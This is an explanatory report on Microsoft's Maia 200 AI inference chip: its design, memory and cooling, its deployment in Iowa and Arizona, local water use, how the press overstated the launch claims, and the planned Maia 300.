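# Where Microsoft runs its Maia 200 chip and what it uses it for

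## What Maia 200 is and why Microsoft built it

Maia 200 is a chip that Microsoft designed to run large language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft announced it on 26 January 2026. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC manufactures it, and Microsoft installs it in the data centers of Azure, its cloud business. Azure groups the data centers in one area into a region, which it offers to customers as a single location.

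Chips of this kind are called accelerators because they speed up the arithmetic of AI models. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and Nvidia sells most of them. Microsoft's *Maia 200* described several uses for the company's own accelerator at launch. The chip would run models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It would support Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the Office programs, and Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that businesses use to build on AI models. It would also help the Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft's own models, produce training material. All of these uses involve inference, the running of a finished model to produce output.

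### How a language model produces text

A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. During inference, the weights stay fixed and the computer uses them to work out a reply to a user's prompt. A company trains a model once or a few times, but it pays for inference every time somebody asks a question. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 Inference Chip to Cut AI Serving Costs* (2026) reports that inference takes a growing share of overall spending as AI services move from trials into daily use. Ma and Patterson, of Google, argue in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the cost of inference decides whether AI is economically viable.

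Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Inference on a prompt has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. The prompt can be tens of thousands of tokens long, since it includes the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's question. In the second, decode, the chip generates the rest of the reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

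For every token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it reuses when it relates later tokens to that one. The chip stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the conversation, and the chip rereads it for every new token.

The two phases strain different parts of the hardware. In prefill, the chip fetches a weight from memory once and uses it for every token in the prompt, so each fetch supports thousands of multiplications. In decode, there is only one new token per conversation, so the chip fetches a weight, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on to the next. The arithmetic units finish almost immediately, then sit idle until more data arrives.

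In the technical paper *Maia 200*, Microsoft engineers Xu, Heddes and colleagues (2026) calculate that arithmetic limits the chip's speed only when a program performs more than about 674 operations for each byte it reads, for 8-bit (one-byte) numbers. Decoding a single conversation takes about two operations per byte, so its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read data.

Operators narrow the gap by batching, which means processing many conversations in the same step so that each weight is fetched once for all of them. On the figures above, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights at about 340 simultaneous conversations. But each conversation has its own key-value cache, which batching doesn't share. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that the part of decode that reads the cache stays limited by memory at any batch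 size.

These caches can be large. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes (GB) at about 4,000 tokens and 43 GB at 128,000. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 would need 618 GB at the longer length, more than the 350 GB its weights need. Model designers have since shrunk the cache by letting parts of the model share keys and values, largely to save memory.

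The imbalance has worsened as chips have improved. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while the rate at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold.

### The specifications and what they are for

The figures that matter for the rest of the story come from Microsoft's launch post.

| Feature | Maia 200 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
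| Manufacturing process | TSMC's 3-nanometer process, over 140 billion transistors | Smaller transistors put more circuitry on one chip and use less energy per operation |
| Arithmetic speed | Over 10 petaFLOPS in FP4, over 5 in FP8 | Sets the pace of prefill |
| Main memory | 216 GB of HBM3e | Holds the model's weights and the key-value caches |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 terabytes per second (TB/s) | Sets the pace of decode |
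| On-chip memory | 272 megabytes (MB) of SRAM | Keeps data in current use next to the arithmetic units |
| Power | 750 watts | The sustained draw that the power supply and cooling must handle |

A petaFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. Maia 200 has six of these stacks. SRAM is much faster memory on the processor itself, but it takes up so much room that a chip can hold only a little of it.

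FP8 and FP4 are number formats of 8 and 4 bits. Four bits allow only sixteen patterns, so FP4 is very coarse, but it takes half the space and reading time of FP8, and Maia 200 multiplies FP4 numbers twice as fast. To limit the loss of precision, each group of 32 numbers can share a scaling factor. Weights tolerate FP4 fairly well. Patel and Singh explain that the intermediate values that pass through the model are harder to store in fewer bits, because in larger models a few of them are around a hundred times bigger than the rest. Maia 200 can therefore multiply FP4 weights by FP8 intermediate values. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, Microsoft engineering executives Dighe and Levin (2026) recommend this mode for speed without loss of accuracy.

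The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, take up 70 GB in FP8. Generating each token requires reading all of them, which takes 10 milliseconds at 7 TB/s, so a single conversation can advance by at most 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. In FP4 the limit doubles to 200. Reading a 43 GB cache adds 6 milliseconds per token. Xu and colleagues give 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical target for services where a user is waiting, and reading the full 216 GB of memory takes about 31. Memory capacity also limits the batch size. With 70 GB of weights loaded, there is room for about 110 conversations of 4,000 tokens or three of 128,000.

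Real programs fall short of these ceilings. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of single-conversation decode on four Nvidia GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the fastest, the H100, reached only 27%. Faster memory therefore does not necessarily produce a proportional increase in token speed. On Maia 200, Xu and colleagues timed thousands of matrix multiplications, the main operation in a language model. In FP8, they reached up to 96% of peak speed when arithmetic was the limit, but no more than 56% of peak bandwidth when memory was. At 56% of peak bandwidth, the 100 tokens per second in the example would fall to 56.

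Models with a trillion parameters, which Xu and colleagues describe as the main demand, need several Maia 200 chips working together. The weights of such a model fill 500 GB even in FP4, more than twice what one chip holds. Microsoft (2026) nevertheless wrote in a press release that a single Maia 200 can "effortlessly" run today's largest AI models. The company mounts four chips on a tray, which gives 864 GB, fills racks with trays, and can network up to 6,144 chips into a cluster.

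### How weights reach the arithmetic units

Moving data takes energy as well as time. Patel and Singh cite measurements from an older generation of chips in which fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation. Much of Maia 200's internal design is meant to get as much use as possible out of each HBM access.

The chip's basic unit is the tile. Each tile has a unit for multiplying matrices, a more flexible processor for the remaining calculations, and its own small memory. Nine or ten tiles form a group with a larger shared memory, and the chip has four such groups. (Microsoft also calls these groups clusters, but they are unrelated to clusters of networked chips.) The tile and group memories make up the 272 MB of SRAM.

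Weights start out in the HBM. A data-movement engine, a circuit that only copies data, brings a block of them into a group's shared memory. If all four groups need the same block, the chip can read it from the HBM once and send it to all of them. A second engine copies a piece of the block into a tile's memory, converting it on the way if the stored format differs from the one the calculation uses. The matrix unit then multiplies that piece while the engines fetch the next block, and hardware signals mark when each unit's data has arrived. At best, the copying and multiplying overlap completely, which is how Xu and colleagues explain the near-peak speeds in their tests.

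Software plans this traffic in advance. According to Microsoft's paper, the program controls exactly what goes where in Maia 200's two levels of on-chip memory. Most processors instead use caches, memories in which the hardware decides by a fixed rule what to keep and what to throw out. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from a chip conference, describes Maia 200's memories as caches, which contradicts Microsoft's paper. Planning ahead suits language models, which go through their weights in a largely predictable order, and it saves the extra circuitry of a cache, which Xu and colleagues put at around 30 to 35% in area and energy. It also makes more work for programmers, who have to tune the most important routines by hand to get the best performance from the chip.

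The chip must still read the weights from HBM again for each token, because its on-chip memory (SRAM) is about one eight-hundredth the size of the HBM, far too small for even a small model with 7 billion weights. The SRAM can hold intermediate results, which leaves more HBM bandwidth for reading the weights. According to Ma and Patterson, Cerebras and Groq built chips that kept everything in SRAM, but language models outgrew them and both companies had to add external memory.

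Microsoft can also tune individual chips for one phase of the work. For prefill, it runs both the arithmetic units and the memory at high speed. For decode, it keeps the memory fast and slows the arithmetic units, which would otherwise be idle while waiting for data. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) similarly argues that in decode, a watt used to read memory yields more tokens than a watt used for arithmetic.

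### Maia 100 and the reasons for an in-house chip

Maia 200 is the successor to Maia 100, which Microsoft presented in November 2023. TSMC made the first chip on an older 5-nanometer process, and Microsoft meant it for both training and inference. Foley (2023), in *Microsoft bets on its own chips to boost Azure, AI workloads*, reported that Microsoft had been testing it with Bing Chat (the chatbot it was then renaming Copilot), the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and AI services for phones. Microsoft also planned to run OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the chip. OpenAI had given feedback on the design, and Microsoft expected the first chips in its data centers early in 2024. It is unclear how much Microsoft went on to use Maia 100 there. Dighe and Levin call Maia 200 the first Microsoft chip and system optimized specifically for inference, a narrower purpose than Maia 100's.

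The reasons Microsoft gave in 2023 for designing its own AI chips have changed little. One was the supply of chips. Axios' *Microsoft debuts its own AI chips* (2023) noted that Nvidia's were scarce. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, spoke in the company's announcement of wanting to "diversify our supply chain". Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) still described an alternative to Nvidia as one of the program's two aims. An in-house design only partly diversifies the supply chain, because Microsoft still depends on TSMC to make the chip and on the few suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, which has been in short supply since 2025. Patel and Singh cite a forecast by the International Energy Agency that the shortage will last at least until the end of 2027.

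Cost is the other motive, and by 2026 it had become the more prominent one. Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware already in its data centers. Performance per dollar means the model output for each dollar spent on the hardware and its operation, though Microsoft has not published its formula. A related measure, tokens per watt, is the number of tokens produced per second for each watt drawn, or tokens per joule. When Microsoft announced plans for a third generation in October 2026, *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, again gave cost savings as a motive.

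Microsoft's case for beating specialist chipmakers on cost is that it owns the chips, some of the models and the applications, and can fit them to one another. The argument has some merit. Ma and Patterson point out that inference accelerators have usually been scaled-down training systems, and that as of January 2026 no GPU or Google accelerator had been designed solely for language-model inference. Buyers of such chips pay for capabilities that decode barely uses. Patel and Singh likewise find that specialized chips do best with stable, very high-volume work, and Copilot seems to fit that description. The risk is that a new kind of model could need a different balance of memory and arithmetic, and a chip takes years to design. Xu and colleagues say they avoided fitting Maia 200 too closely to current models, but that can't be tested until new kinds of models arrive.

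Microsoft has hedged against this risk by keeping other makers' hardware. Signal65's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* emphasizes that Azure continues to run accelerators from Nvidia and AMD alongside Maia 200. According to Dighe and Levin, Microsoft designed the new system to the same rack and power standards as its GPU systems so that both can be installed in the same building, and operators can assign work to either with the same tools.

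## The first site, near Des Moines, Iowa

Microsoft announced on 26 January 2026 that it had deployed its first Maia 200 systems in an Azure region near Des Moines, Iowa, and that a region near Phoenix, Arizona, would follow. The launch post names no campus or building. It also gives no number of chips or racks, so "deployed" could mean a handful of racks or several thousand chips.

### The region and its campuses

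The region that the launch post calls "US Central" is almost certainly Central US, since Azure has no region named "US Central" and Microsoft's *Azure regions list* places only Central US in Iowa. The post also changes the word order in the name of the Phoenix region, West US 3. Central US has availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power, cooling and networks, so that a failure in one group leaves the others running.

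*Microsoft datacenters in Iowa* (2025), a company fact sheet published three months before the announcement, lists data centers only in the suburb of West Des Moines. Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa* counts five Microsoft sites there, each with several buildings. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft gains planning approval for Ginger East data center project* names four of the company's campuses in the city: Alluvion, Osmium, and the newer Ginger East and Ginger West. Microsoft plans about 1.8 million square feet (167,000 square meters) of data center on each Ginger campus. Construction at Ginger East will last until about mid-2028, according to Microsoft's *Ginger East datacenter construction update*. Wisconsin Public Radio reported an estimated investment of $5 billion to $6 billion in the city's Microsoft data centers.

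The Maia 200 racks are probably on one of these campuses, unless Microsoft rents space elsewhere in the area.

Little is public about the campuses' power supply. The fact sheet does not list a capacity in megawatts or an electricity supplier. It mentions only the backup generators, which Microsoft is converting to a renewable biofuel. On its *Iowa* page, Microsoft promises to pay enough for its electricity that its data centers do not raise local prices.

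### From tray to cluster

The smallest unit Microsoft installs is a tray of four chips. Each chip is linked to the other three by cable or circuit board, with no switch in between. Dighe and Levin call this group a Fully Connected Quad.

The direct links matter for models that must be divided among several chips. One common method, tensor parallelism, cuts each matrix of weights into pieces and gives each chip one piece. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips must exchange their parts and add them up before the next step. They do this in every layer, for every token. A Maia 200 chip can send 1.4 TB/s and receive 1.4 TB/s at the same time. Microsoft's headline figure of 2.8 TB/s adds the two directions together. The chip reads its own HBM five times as fast as it can send data to other chips, so traffic between chips can easily become the slowest part.

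Dighe and Levin write that in many other systems, even this local traffic passes through external switches, which adds delay, power use and cabling. Maia 200's direct links keep the heaviest traffic inside the tray. A trillion-parameter model in FP4 would leave 364 GB of the tray's memory for key-value caches and other data, so in principle it could run on one tray without sending anything through a switch.

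Larger models, or larger batches of conversations, need several trays. Microsoft stacks the trays in racks and connects them through Ethernet switches, within a rack and between racks. Ethernet is the standard for data center networks, and many companies make switches for it, so Microsoft avoids depending on one supplier's proprietary network.

A conventional Ethernet network usually sends all the packets of one transfer along the same path, so a busy path can delay the transfer while other paths are idle. When dozens of chips are waiting to add up their partial results, one late packet delays all of them. Microsoft therefore runs its own protocol, the AI Transport Layer, on top of Ethernet. It spreads the packets of a single transfer over many paths and regulates the flow when the network is congested. The circuitry for this is on the Maia 200 chip itself, which saves the cost and power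 of a separate network card.

A Microsoft software library plans the exchanges to suit this layout. The chips in a tray can first add up their results over the direct links, so only the tray's total has to cross the switches. The library also overlaps communication with calculation, so the arithmetic units spend less time waiting.

The network can connect up to 6,144 chips, or 1,536 trays. Microsoft's January posts do not describe the switches, but Glenn Lockwood infers in his notes on Maia 200 that they have 128 ports. The network's size supports this. In a standard two-level network, each lower switch uses half its ports for chips and half for the upper level, so switches with *k* ports can connect *k*²/2 chips. Switches with 64 ports could therefore connect only 2,048 chips, which is too few, while switches with 128 ports could connect 8,192.

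A cluster of 6,144 chips, the most the design allows, would hold about 1.3 million GB of HBM, and the chips alone would draw 4.6 megawatts. Microsoft has not said that it built a cluster of that size in Iowa. Dighe and Levin also explain that they kept the network lighter than one for training, because chips that run a finished model need to synchronize less than chips that train one. The lighter network would presumably make Maia 200 less suitable if Microsoft later wanted to train large models on it.

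### Cooling hot racks in halls built for air

The four accelerators in a tray each give off 750 watts of heat, for a total of 3 kilowatts, about as much as two domestic fan heaters, and a rack holds many trays. Older data centers remove heat by blowing cool air through the racks, but a given volume of water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat as air for the same rise in temperature. *Next Generation HXU* (2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure Infrastructure Blog, reports that some modern AI racks give off more than 200 kilowatts, far more than halls built for air cooling can handle. It describes refitting whole buildings with liquid cooling as costly and disruptive.

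Microsoft gets around this with a heat exchanger unit, a cabinet beside the rack. A Microsoft diagram (2025) shows its parts. A cold plate, a metal block with liquid running through it, sits on the processor and absorbs its heat. The warm liquid flows through a hose to the cabinet, where it passes through a large heat exchanger core that works much like a car radiator. Fans blow air from the hall through the core to carry the heat away, and pumps send the cooled liquid back to the chips in a closed loop.

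Microsoft built its first "sidekick" cooling unit for Maia 100. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Unveils Custom-Designed Data Center AI Chips, Racks and Liquid Cooling* reported that the company put one next to each Maia 100 rack because its existing data centers were not designed for large liquid chillers. Maia 200 uses a second-generation unit. The 2025 post describes a unit with twice the first one's cooling capacity in the same floor space. It can remove more than 240 kilowatts per rack and has spare pumps and fans in case one fails. The post does not name Maia 200, but the description fits. At 240 kilowatts, one unit could handle the heat of 320 Maia 200 chips if nothing else in the rack produced heat.

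The unit moves heat off a small, hot chip and out of a crowded rack, but the heat still ends up in the air of the hall. The building has to remove as much heat as before, so the number of these racks a hall can take still depends on its air cooling.

Maia 200 can also go into data centers with liquid cooling throughout, according to Dighe and Levin. Microsoft has not said which kind it used in Iowa, but according to its October 2025 fact sheet, outside air and evaporating water cool all the existing Iowa facilities. If the first racks went into one of them, they most likely needed the heat exchanger unit.

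### Water use in West Des Moines

All About Circuits described Maia 200's closed-loop liquid cooling as "designed for zero water waste". That may be true of the loop between the chips and the heat exchanger, but it does not cover the cooling of the building around them.

Outside air alone cools Microsoft's existing Iowa buildings for most of the year. When the temperature rises above 85°F (29.4°C), water flows into the cooling system, and some of it evaporates and cools the incoming air. The rest circulates two to five times before most of it drains to the local treatment plant. Microsoft says it needs water for cooling less than 15% of the year.

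The amounts are still large. The West Des Moines data centers used nearly 70 million gallons (265 million liters) in 2024, according to Wisconsin Public Radio, and 48.75 million gallons in the first nine months of 2025, according to Business Record. Use varies greatly with the weather. Techstrong IT's *Microsoft moves ahead with zero water data centers in West Des Moines* reports 2.1 million gallons for May 2025, when Microsoft ranked sixth among the city's water users. Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025) puts the monthly maximum at 11.5 million gallons. Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026) found that Microsoft was one of the city's three largest users over the past five years, and heavier use in hot weather would explain why it ranked only sixth in May.

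Residents also water their lawns in the hot months. In June 2025, high nitrate levels in two rivers limited the supply of treated water, and the regional utility banned lawn watering. Officials at West Des Moines Water Works said the ban would have been necessary even without the data centers. According to Business Record, Microsoft uses 2% to 7% of the water the utility pumps each month, while lawns and irrigation use about 40% at peak times. Microsoft has spent $25 million on local water infrastructure, including a water tower and a storage well.

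For new buildings, Microsoft has a different design that recirculates cooling water instead of relying on evaporation. Microsoft acknowledged in *Sustainable by design* (2024) that this takes slightly more electricity over a year. In January 2026, ten days before the Maia 200 announcement, Axios reported that the next two buildings in West Des Moines, including the fifth at Ginger East, would use this design. Neither building was complete when Microsoft announced that the chip was already in place.

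These water figures cover whole campuses full of other equipment, so they don't show how much water Maia 200 uses. Microsoft has published no separate figures for the halls that contain the chip.

### What Azure's control plane does

The racks also have to become part of Azure. A cloud manages its machines with software called the control plane, which tracks which machines exist and whether they are healthy, installs their software and decides what runs where.

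When technicians install a new Maia 200 tray, the control plane can automatically bring it into service and then assign it work. While the tray runs, the control plane collects measurements from the chips and the rack and checks for faults. It also distributes updates to the firmware, the basic software built into the hardware, and coordinates maintenance across several racks to keep the service running. Dighe and Levin describe a separate channel on the chip for this management traffic, which lets operators diagnose or recover the chip even if the main data connections are overloaded.

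The same control plane tools also manage Microsoft's GPUs, so an operator can choose between GPUs and Maia 200 based on cost, speed or availability without rewriting the software that distributes the work. The model still needs a version that runs well on each type of chip, which the control plane does not provide.

Carroll (2026), in *Microsoft Brings Maia 200 Accelerators Online in Azure*, reported that chief executive Satya Nadella had confirmed the chip was live in Azure. Carroll presented it as another option for customers, but Bloomberg wrote on the same day that it was not clear when Azure users would be able to use servers with the chip. The chip could be live in Azure without being available to customers, because Microsoft can run its own services on machines it does not rent out.

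### How quickly Microsoft installed the chip

Microsoft said AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the arrival of the first packaged chips, which are mounted with their memory and ready to connect. It also said the time from first silicon (the first chips back from the factory) to the first rack in a data center was less than half that of "comparable AI infrastructure programs".

In its launch post, Microsoft credits early preparation. Before the chip existed, engineers simulated how it would calculate and communicate when running language models, and used those simulations to develop the chip, network and software together. They also tested the network and the cooling unit early. This could plausibly save months, because software teams otherwise have to wait for working hardware, and a problem with the cooling or the network can delay a finished chip.

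But Microsoft did not name the comparable programs, which could be its own Maia 100, other companies' chips or a mixture, or give its own time in weeks or months. A reduction from two years to under one would fit the claim, as would one from eight months to under four. The first claim is also hard to interpret because Microsoft did not name the models. A small test model running within days would show that the chip worked, but a large commercial model running at full speed would be a much greater achievement.

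Neither claim covers the years of design before the first chip was made. Microsoft presented Maia 200 twenty-six months after Maia 100. In SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026), analyst Holger Mueller called the wait long, putting it at three years, and saw Microsoft's next challenge as matching the yearly releases of Nvidia and Google.

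### What was running on the first day

The launch post describes Maia 200 as already installed but most of its work as still to come. The chip "is deployed" near Des Moines. It "will serve" several models, including GPT-5.2, which was OpenAI's latest at the time, and the Superintelligence team "will use" it. Dighe and Levin likewise wrote that the chip "will be part of" the infrastructure for GPT-5.2, and they kept that wording when they updated their post on 30 January. Microsoft's European press release described even the installation as still to come, saying the chip "will initially be deployed" in US regions.

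Much of the press went further. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the chip was "already running workloads" in Iowa and, citing Microsoft, that it "is powering" GPT-5.2, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the Superintelligence team's projects. SiliconANGLE also reported that these uses were already under way. DataCenterNews' *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 AI chip to cut token costs* (2026) said the chip was running "in production". The subheading of eWeek's *Microsoft Introduces Maia 200, Its Most Powerful AI Chip Yet* said the chip was "already hard at work" on Copilot and GPT-5.2, but the text said it "will power" Copilot. All About Circuits counted Phoenix among the sites already in operation, although Microsoft's announcement had listed it as next.

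Other reports were more cautious. Reuters reported in *Microsoft rolls out next generation of AI chips, aims at Nvidia's software* (2026) that the chip was coming online "this week" in an Iowa data center, and Bloomberg said it was still "making its way" to the state. Several of the bolder reports attribute their wording to Microsoft, so the company may have told journalists more than it put in the launch post.

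Some outlets also changed the performance claims. Microsoft said Maia 200 had three times the peak FP4 speed of Amazon's third-generation Trainium and a higher peak FP8 speed than Google's seventh-generation TPU. GeekWire and SiliconANGLE reported these specifications as benchmark results, which would be measurements of performance on actual tasks. SiliconANGLE also described the 30% gain in performance per dollar as an improvement over Maia 100, but Microsoft had compared Maia 200 with the latest hardware in its data centers.

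On Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026, Nadella told investors that the company had "brought online" Maia 200 earlier that week. The uses he listed were still ahead. "We will be scaling this", he said, starting with inference and synthetic data for the Superintelligence team, along with inference for Copilot and Foundry. TechCrunch's *Microsoft won’t stop buying AI chips from Nvidia, AMD* (2026) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads that team, had written on launch day that it "will be the first to use Maia 200". If his team had not yet started, GPT-5.2 was probably not yet serving customers on the chip.

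Later in the call, though, Nadella spoke of "running a GPT-5.2" on Maia 200 and, according to the transcript, praised its performance in "gems at SP4". He almost certainly said "GEMMs at FP4". GEMM is an engineering abbreviation for matrix multiplication. Microsoft had probably run at least the main calculations of GPT-5.2 on the chip and measured their speed, but it could have done so in a laboratory, without customers.

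Microsoft's statements indicate that it had Maia 200 hardware installed in Iowa and switched it on in the week of 26 January, and that its engineers had already run some AI models on the chip. Nothing Microsoft published in January establishes that the Iowa racks were answering requests from users of ChatGPT, Copilot or Foundry on 26 January.

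## Arizona, Europe, Australia and the plan for 2027

When Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, it named one further site, the Azure region West US 3 near Phoenix, Arizona. In its launch post, Microsoft gave no date for that site and said only that "future regions" would follow. Computer Weekly reported at the time that Microsoft could not give a date for availability outside the United States. Since then, Microsoft has disclosed the chip's locations mostly in single sentences in earnings calls and announcements, which show that something had happened by a certain date but not when it began.

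### Phoenix

On Microsoft's earnings call of 29 April 2026, Nadella said that Maia 200 "is now live in our Iowa and Arizona datacenters". Arizona was still "coming next" on 26 January, so the chip went live there between those dates. Nadella did not name the region, but he presumably meant West US 3.

He also did not explain whether "live" meant serving customers, which Microsoft's January statements about Iowa had left open too. On the 29 July call, Nadella said that Maia 200 was supporting models from OpenAI and from Microsoft's own MAI family. But he did not say which site ran which models, so Arizona's part remains unclear.

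It is also unclear whether the second installation went faster than the first. Microsoft tracks "dock-to-live" time, from the delivery of hardware to its first use. For new GPUs in Microsoft's biggest regions, Nadella reported that this time fell by nearly 20% between January and April, and Microsoft said on its July call that it fell by nearly 50% over the fiscal year. Nadella's prepared remarks on those calls included no such figure for Maia 200.

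### Europe and Australia

In July, Nadella said only that Maia 200 "continues to scale". The first sign that it was being deployed outside the United States came on 12 October, when Microsoft announced its successor, Maia 300. Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI, reported that Maia 200 was already being deployed across the United States, Europe and Australia.

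The report does not name any Azure regions or European countries. Azure has several regions in Australia and many more in Europe. "Being deployed" is weaker than "live", the word Nadella used for Iowa and Arizona, and could describe racks that serve customers or racks that technicians are still connecting. On the next earnings call, on 28 October, Nadella praised Maia 200's efficiency but again named no sites, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

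Shorter delays are probably not the main reason to put the chip on other continents. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers per second, so the trip from Iowa to western Europe and back takes at least 70 milliseconds, and the trip to Sydney and back about 140. A person chatting with a model waits for this once, before the first token arrives, and the rest of the reply then streams in. The wait is short compared with the six to nine seconds that a 300-token reply takes at 20 to 30 milliseconds per token.

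Distance matters more for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. An agent in Sydney that called a model in Iowa 200 times in a row would spend 28 seconds just waiting for data to travel. For most services, though, location probably depends more on whether customers require their data to stay in a certain country or region, and on the availability of buildings and power.

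### How many Maia 200 chips Microsoft has installed

Nadella did not say how many chips there were in his prepared remarks on the April, July and October calls. The 6,144 cited in many articles is the design limit for one cluster, and Microsoft may have built several clusters of that size or none.

Peddie (2026), in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, writes that a Maia 300 rack holds 96 accelerators, twice as many as its predecessor. A Maia 200 rack therefore holds 48 accelerators in 12 trays, and a full cluster fills 128 racks.

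"Continues to scale" could describe two Maia 200 clusters or a deployment ten times as large. Two clusters would be a tiny part of Microsoft's total growth. Nadella said the company added about a gigawatt of data center capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The chips in a full Maia 200 cluster draw 4.6 megawatts, so if Microsoft had built one cluster in Iowa and another in Arizona by the end of June, their 12,288 chips would have drawn less than half a percent of those two gigawatts.

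GPUs still make up much of what Microsoft installs. On the October call, Nadella said Nvidia's GB300 accounted for most of the new GPUs in the company's biggest regions, and the first of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, had arrived. He mentioned the Maia systems alongside hardware from Nvidia and AMD but didn't give the share of each.

### The announcement of 12 October 2026

Nadella announced the plan in a post on X, calling it Microsoft's "biggest bet yet on our own silicon". From 2027 onward, the company intends to install enough Maia chips to draw several gigawatts of power. Peddie notes that a typical nuclear reactor produces roughly one gigawatt. Microsoft also plans to make Maia chips the main inference system for its own products and services, and Maia 300 will lead the expansion.

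Until then, Microsoft had presented Maia 200 as one part of a mixed fleet. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) also reports Microsoft's new aim of making Maia the primary system. This aim covers only inference for Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot. Microsoft can still train models on GPUs, and the aim leaves open what Azure customers will use when they rent accelerators or run their own models.

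"Primary" is also undefined. Peddie points out that Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will handle, measured by requests, computing power or money. Maia could be the largest single system behind Copilot and still process less than half of its requests, if several kinds of GPU shared the rest.

ANI says the multi-gigawatt deployment covers the whole Maia family, while Reuters says it covers only Maia 300. Both say it will start in 2027, but neither says when the total will pass two gigawatts.

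### What changes with Maia 300

Maia 300 also has four chips per tray, but each rack holds twice as many trays as a Maia 200 rack. The table's Maia 300 figures come from Peddie and ANI. The Maia 200 rack totals follow from its 48 chips per rack, except for the power total, which is an estimate.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| HBM per chip | 216 GB | 288 GB |
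| Memory bandwidth per chip | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| HBM per rack | 10.4 TB | 27.6 TB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 336 TB/s | about 1,700 TB/s |
| Power per rack | probably 60 kW or more | up to 167 kW |
| Most chips in one network | 6,144 | 12,288 |

Microsoft expects a full Maia 300 rack to produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Part of the increase comes from the Maia 300 rack having more chips. Peddie calculates that the gain per chip is about 3.5 times.

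Most of that improvement comes from faster memory, since each new chip reads its HBM about 2.5 times as fast as the old one. For a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, the maximum speed of a single conversation would rise from 100 to about 257 tokens per second. Arithmetic speed improves by at most 36%, according to Peddie.

With twice the chips and about 2.5 times the bandwidth per chip, a rack has roughly five times the bandwidth, which doesn't fully explain a sevenfold gain. Smaller number formats could account for much of the difference. Maia 300 can store numbers in fewer than three bits and convert them in hardware when needed. Weights stored in three bits instead of four take a quarter less time to read, which would raise the fivefold gain to almost seven. The larger memory also leaves room for bigger batches. These are possible explanations, and the gain on any real model will depend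 on how well it works with such low-precision numbers.

The power estimate for the older rack comes from another Microsoft claim, that a Maia 300 rack delivers more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of a Maia 200 rack. If the new rack produces seven times the tokens at 2.5 times the efficiency, it draws 2.8 times the power, which puts the old rack at about 60 kilowatts. The old rack's 48 chips account for 36 kilowatts of that. The estimate is rough because Microsoft stated one figure as a maximum and the other as a minimum, but it shows that much of the extra output comes from using more electricity.

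The 167-kilowatt rack uses about 1.7 kilowatts per Maia 300, including each chip's share of the other equipment. Reuters gives 142 kilowatts for an Nvidia GB300 rack with 72 GPUs, or just under 2 kilowatts per GPU. Microsoft also claims 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading GPU systems, though Reuters notes that the company did not name those systems.

Liquid cooling removes more than 80% of the new rack's heat, and air removes the rest. Operators can connect the rack to a building's own cooling water supply or put a heat exchanger unit next to it, as with Maia 200. Microsoft's second-generation unit can remove 240 kilowatts, which would be enough. Microsoft could then put Maia 300 in older halls like those in Iowa, provided the hall's air cooling could absorb the heat.

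The network also changes, with direct links connecting only pairs of chips instead of all four in a tray, and six switch chips connecting all 96 accelerators in the rack. Optical switches connect up to 128 racks into what Microsoft calls a superpod. Tensor parallelism, which makes chips exchange partial results in every layer, stays within a rack. Methods that need less frequent exchanges, such as giving each group of chips a different set of layers, can extend across racks.

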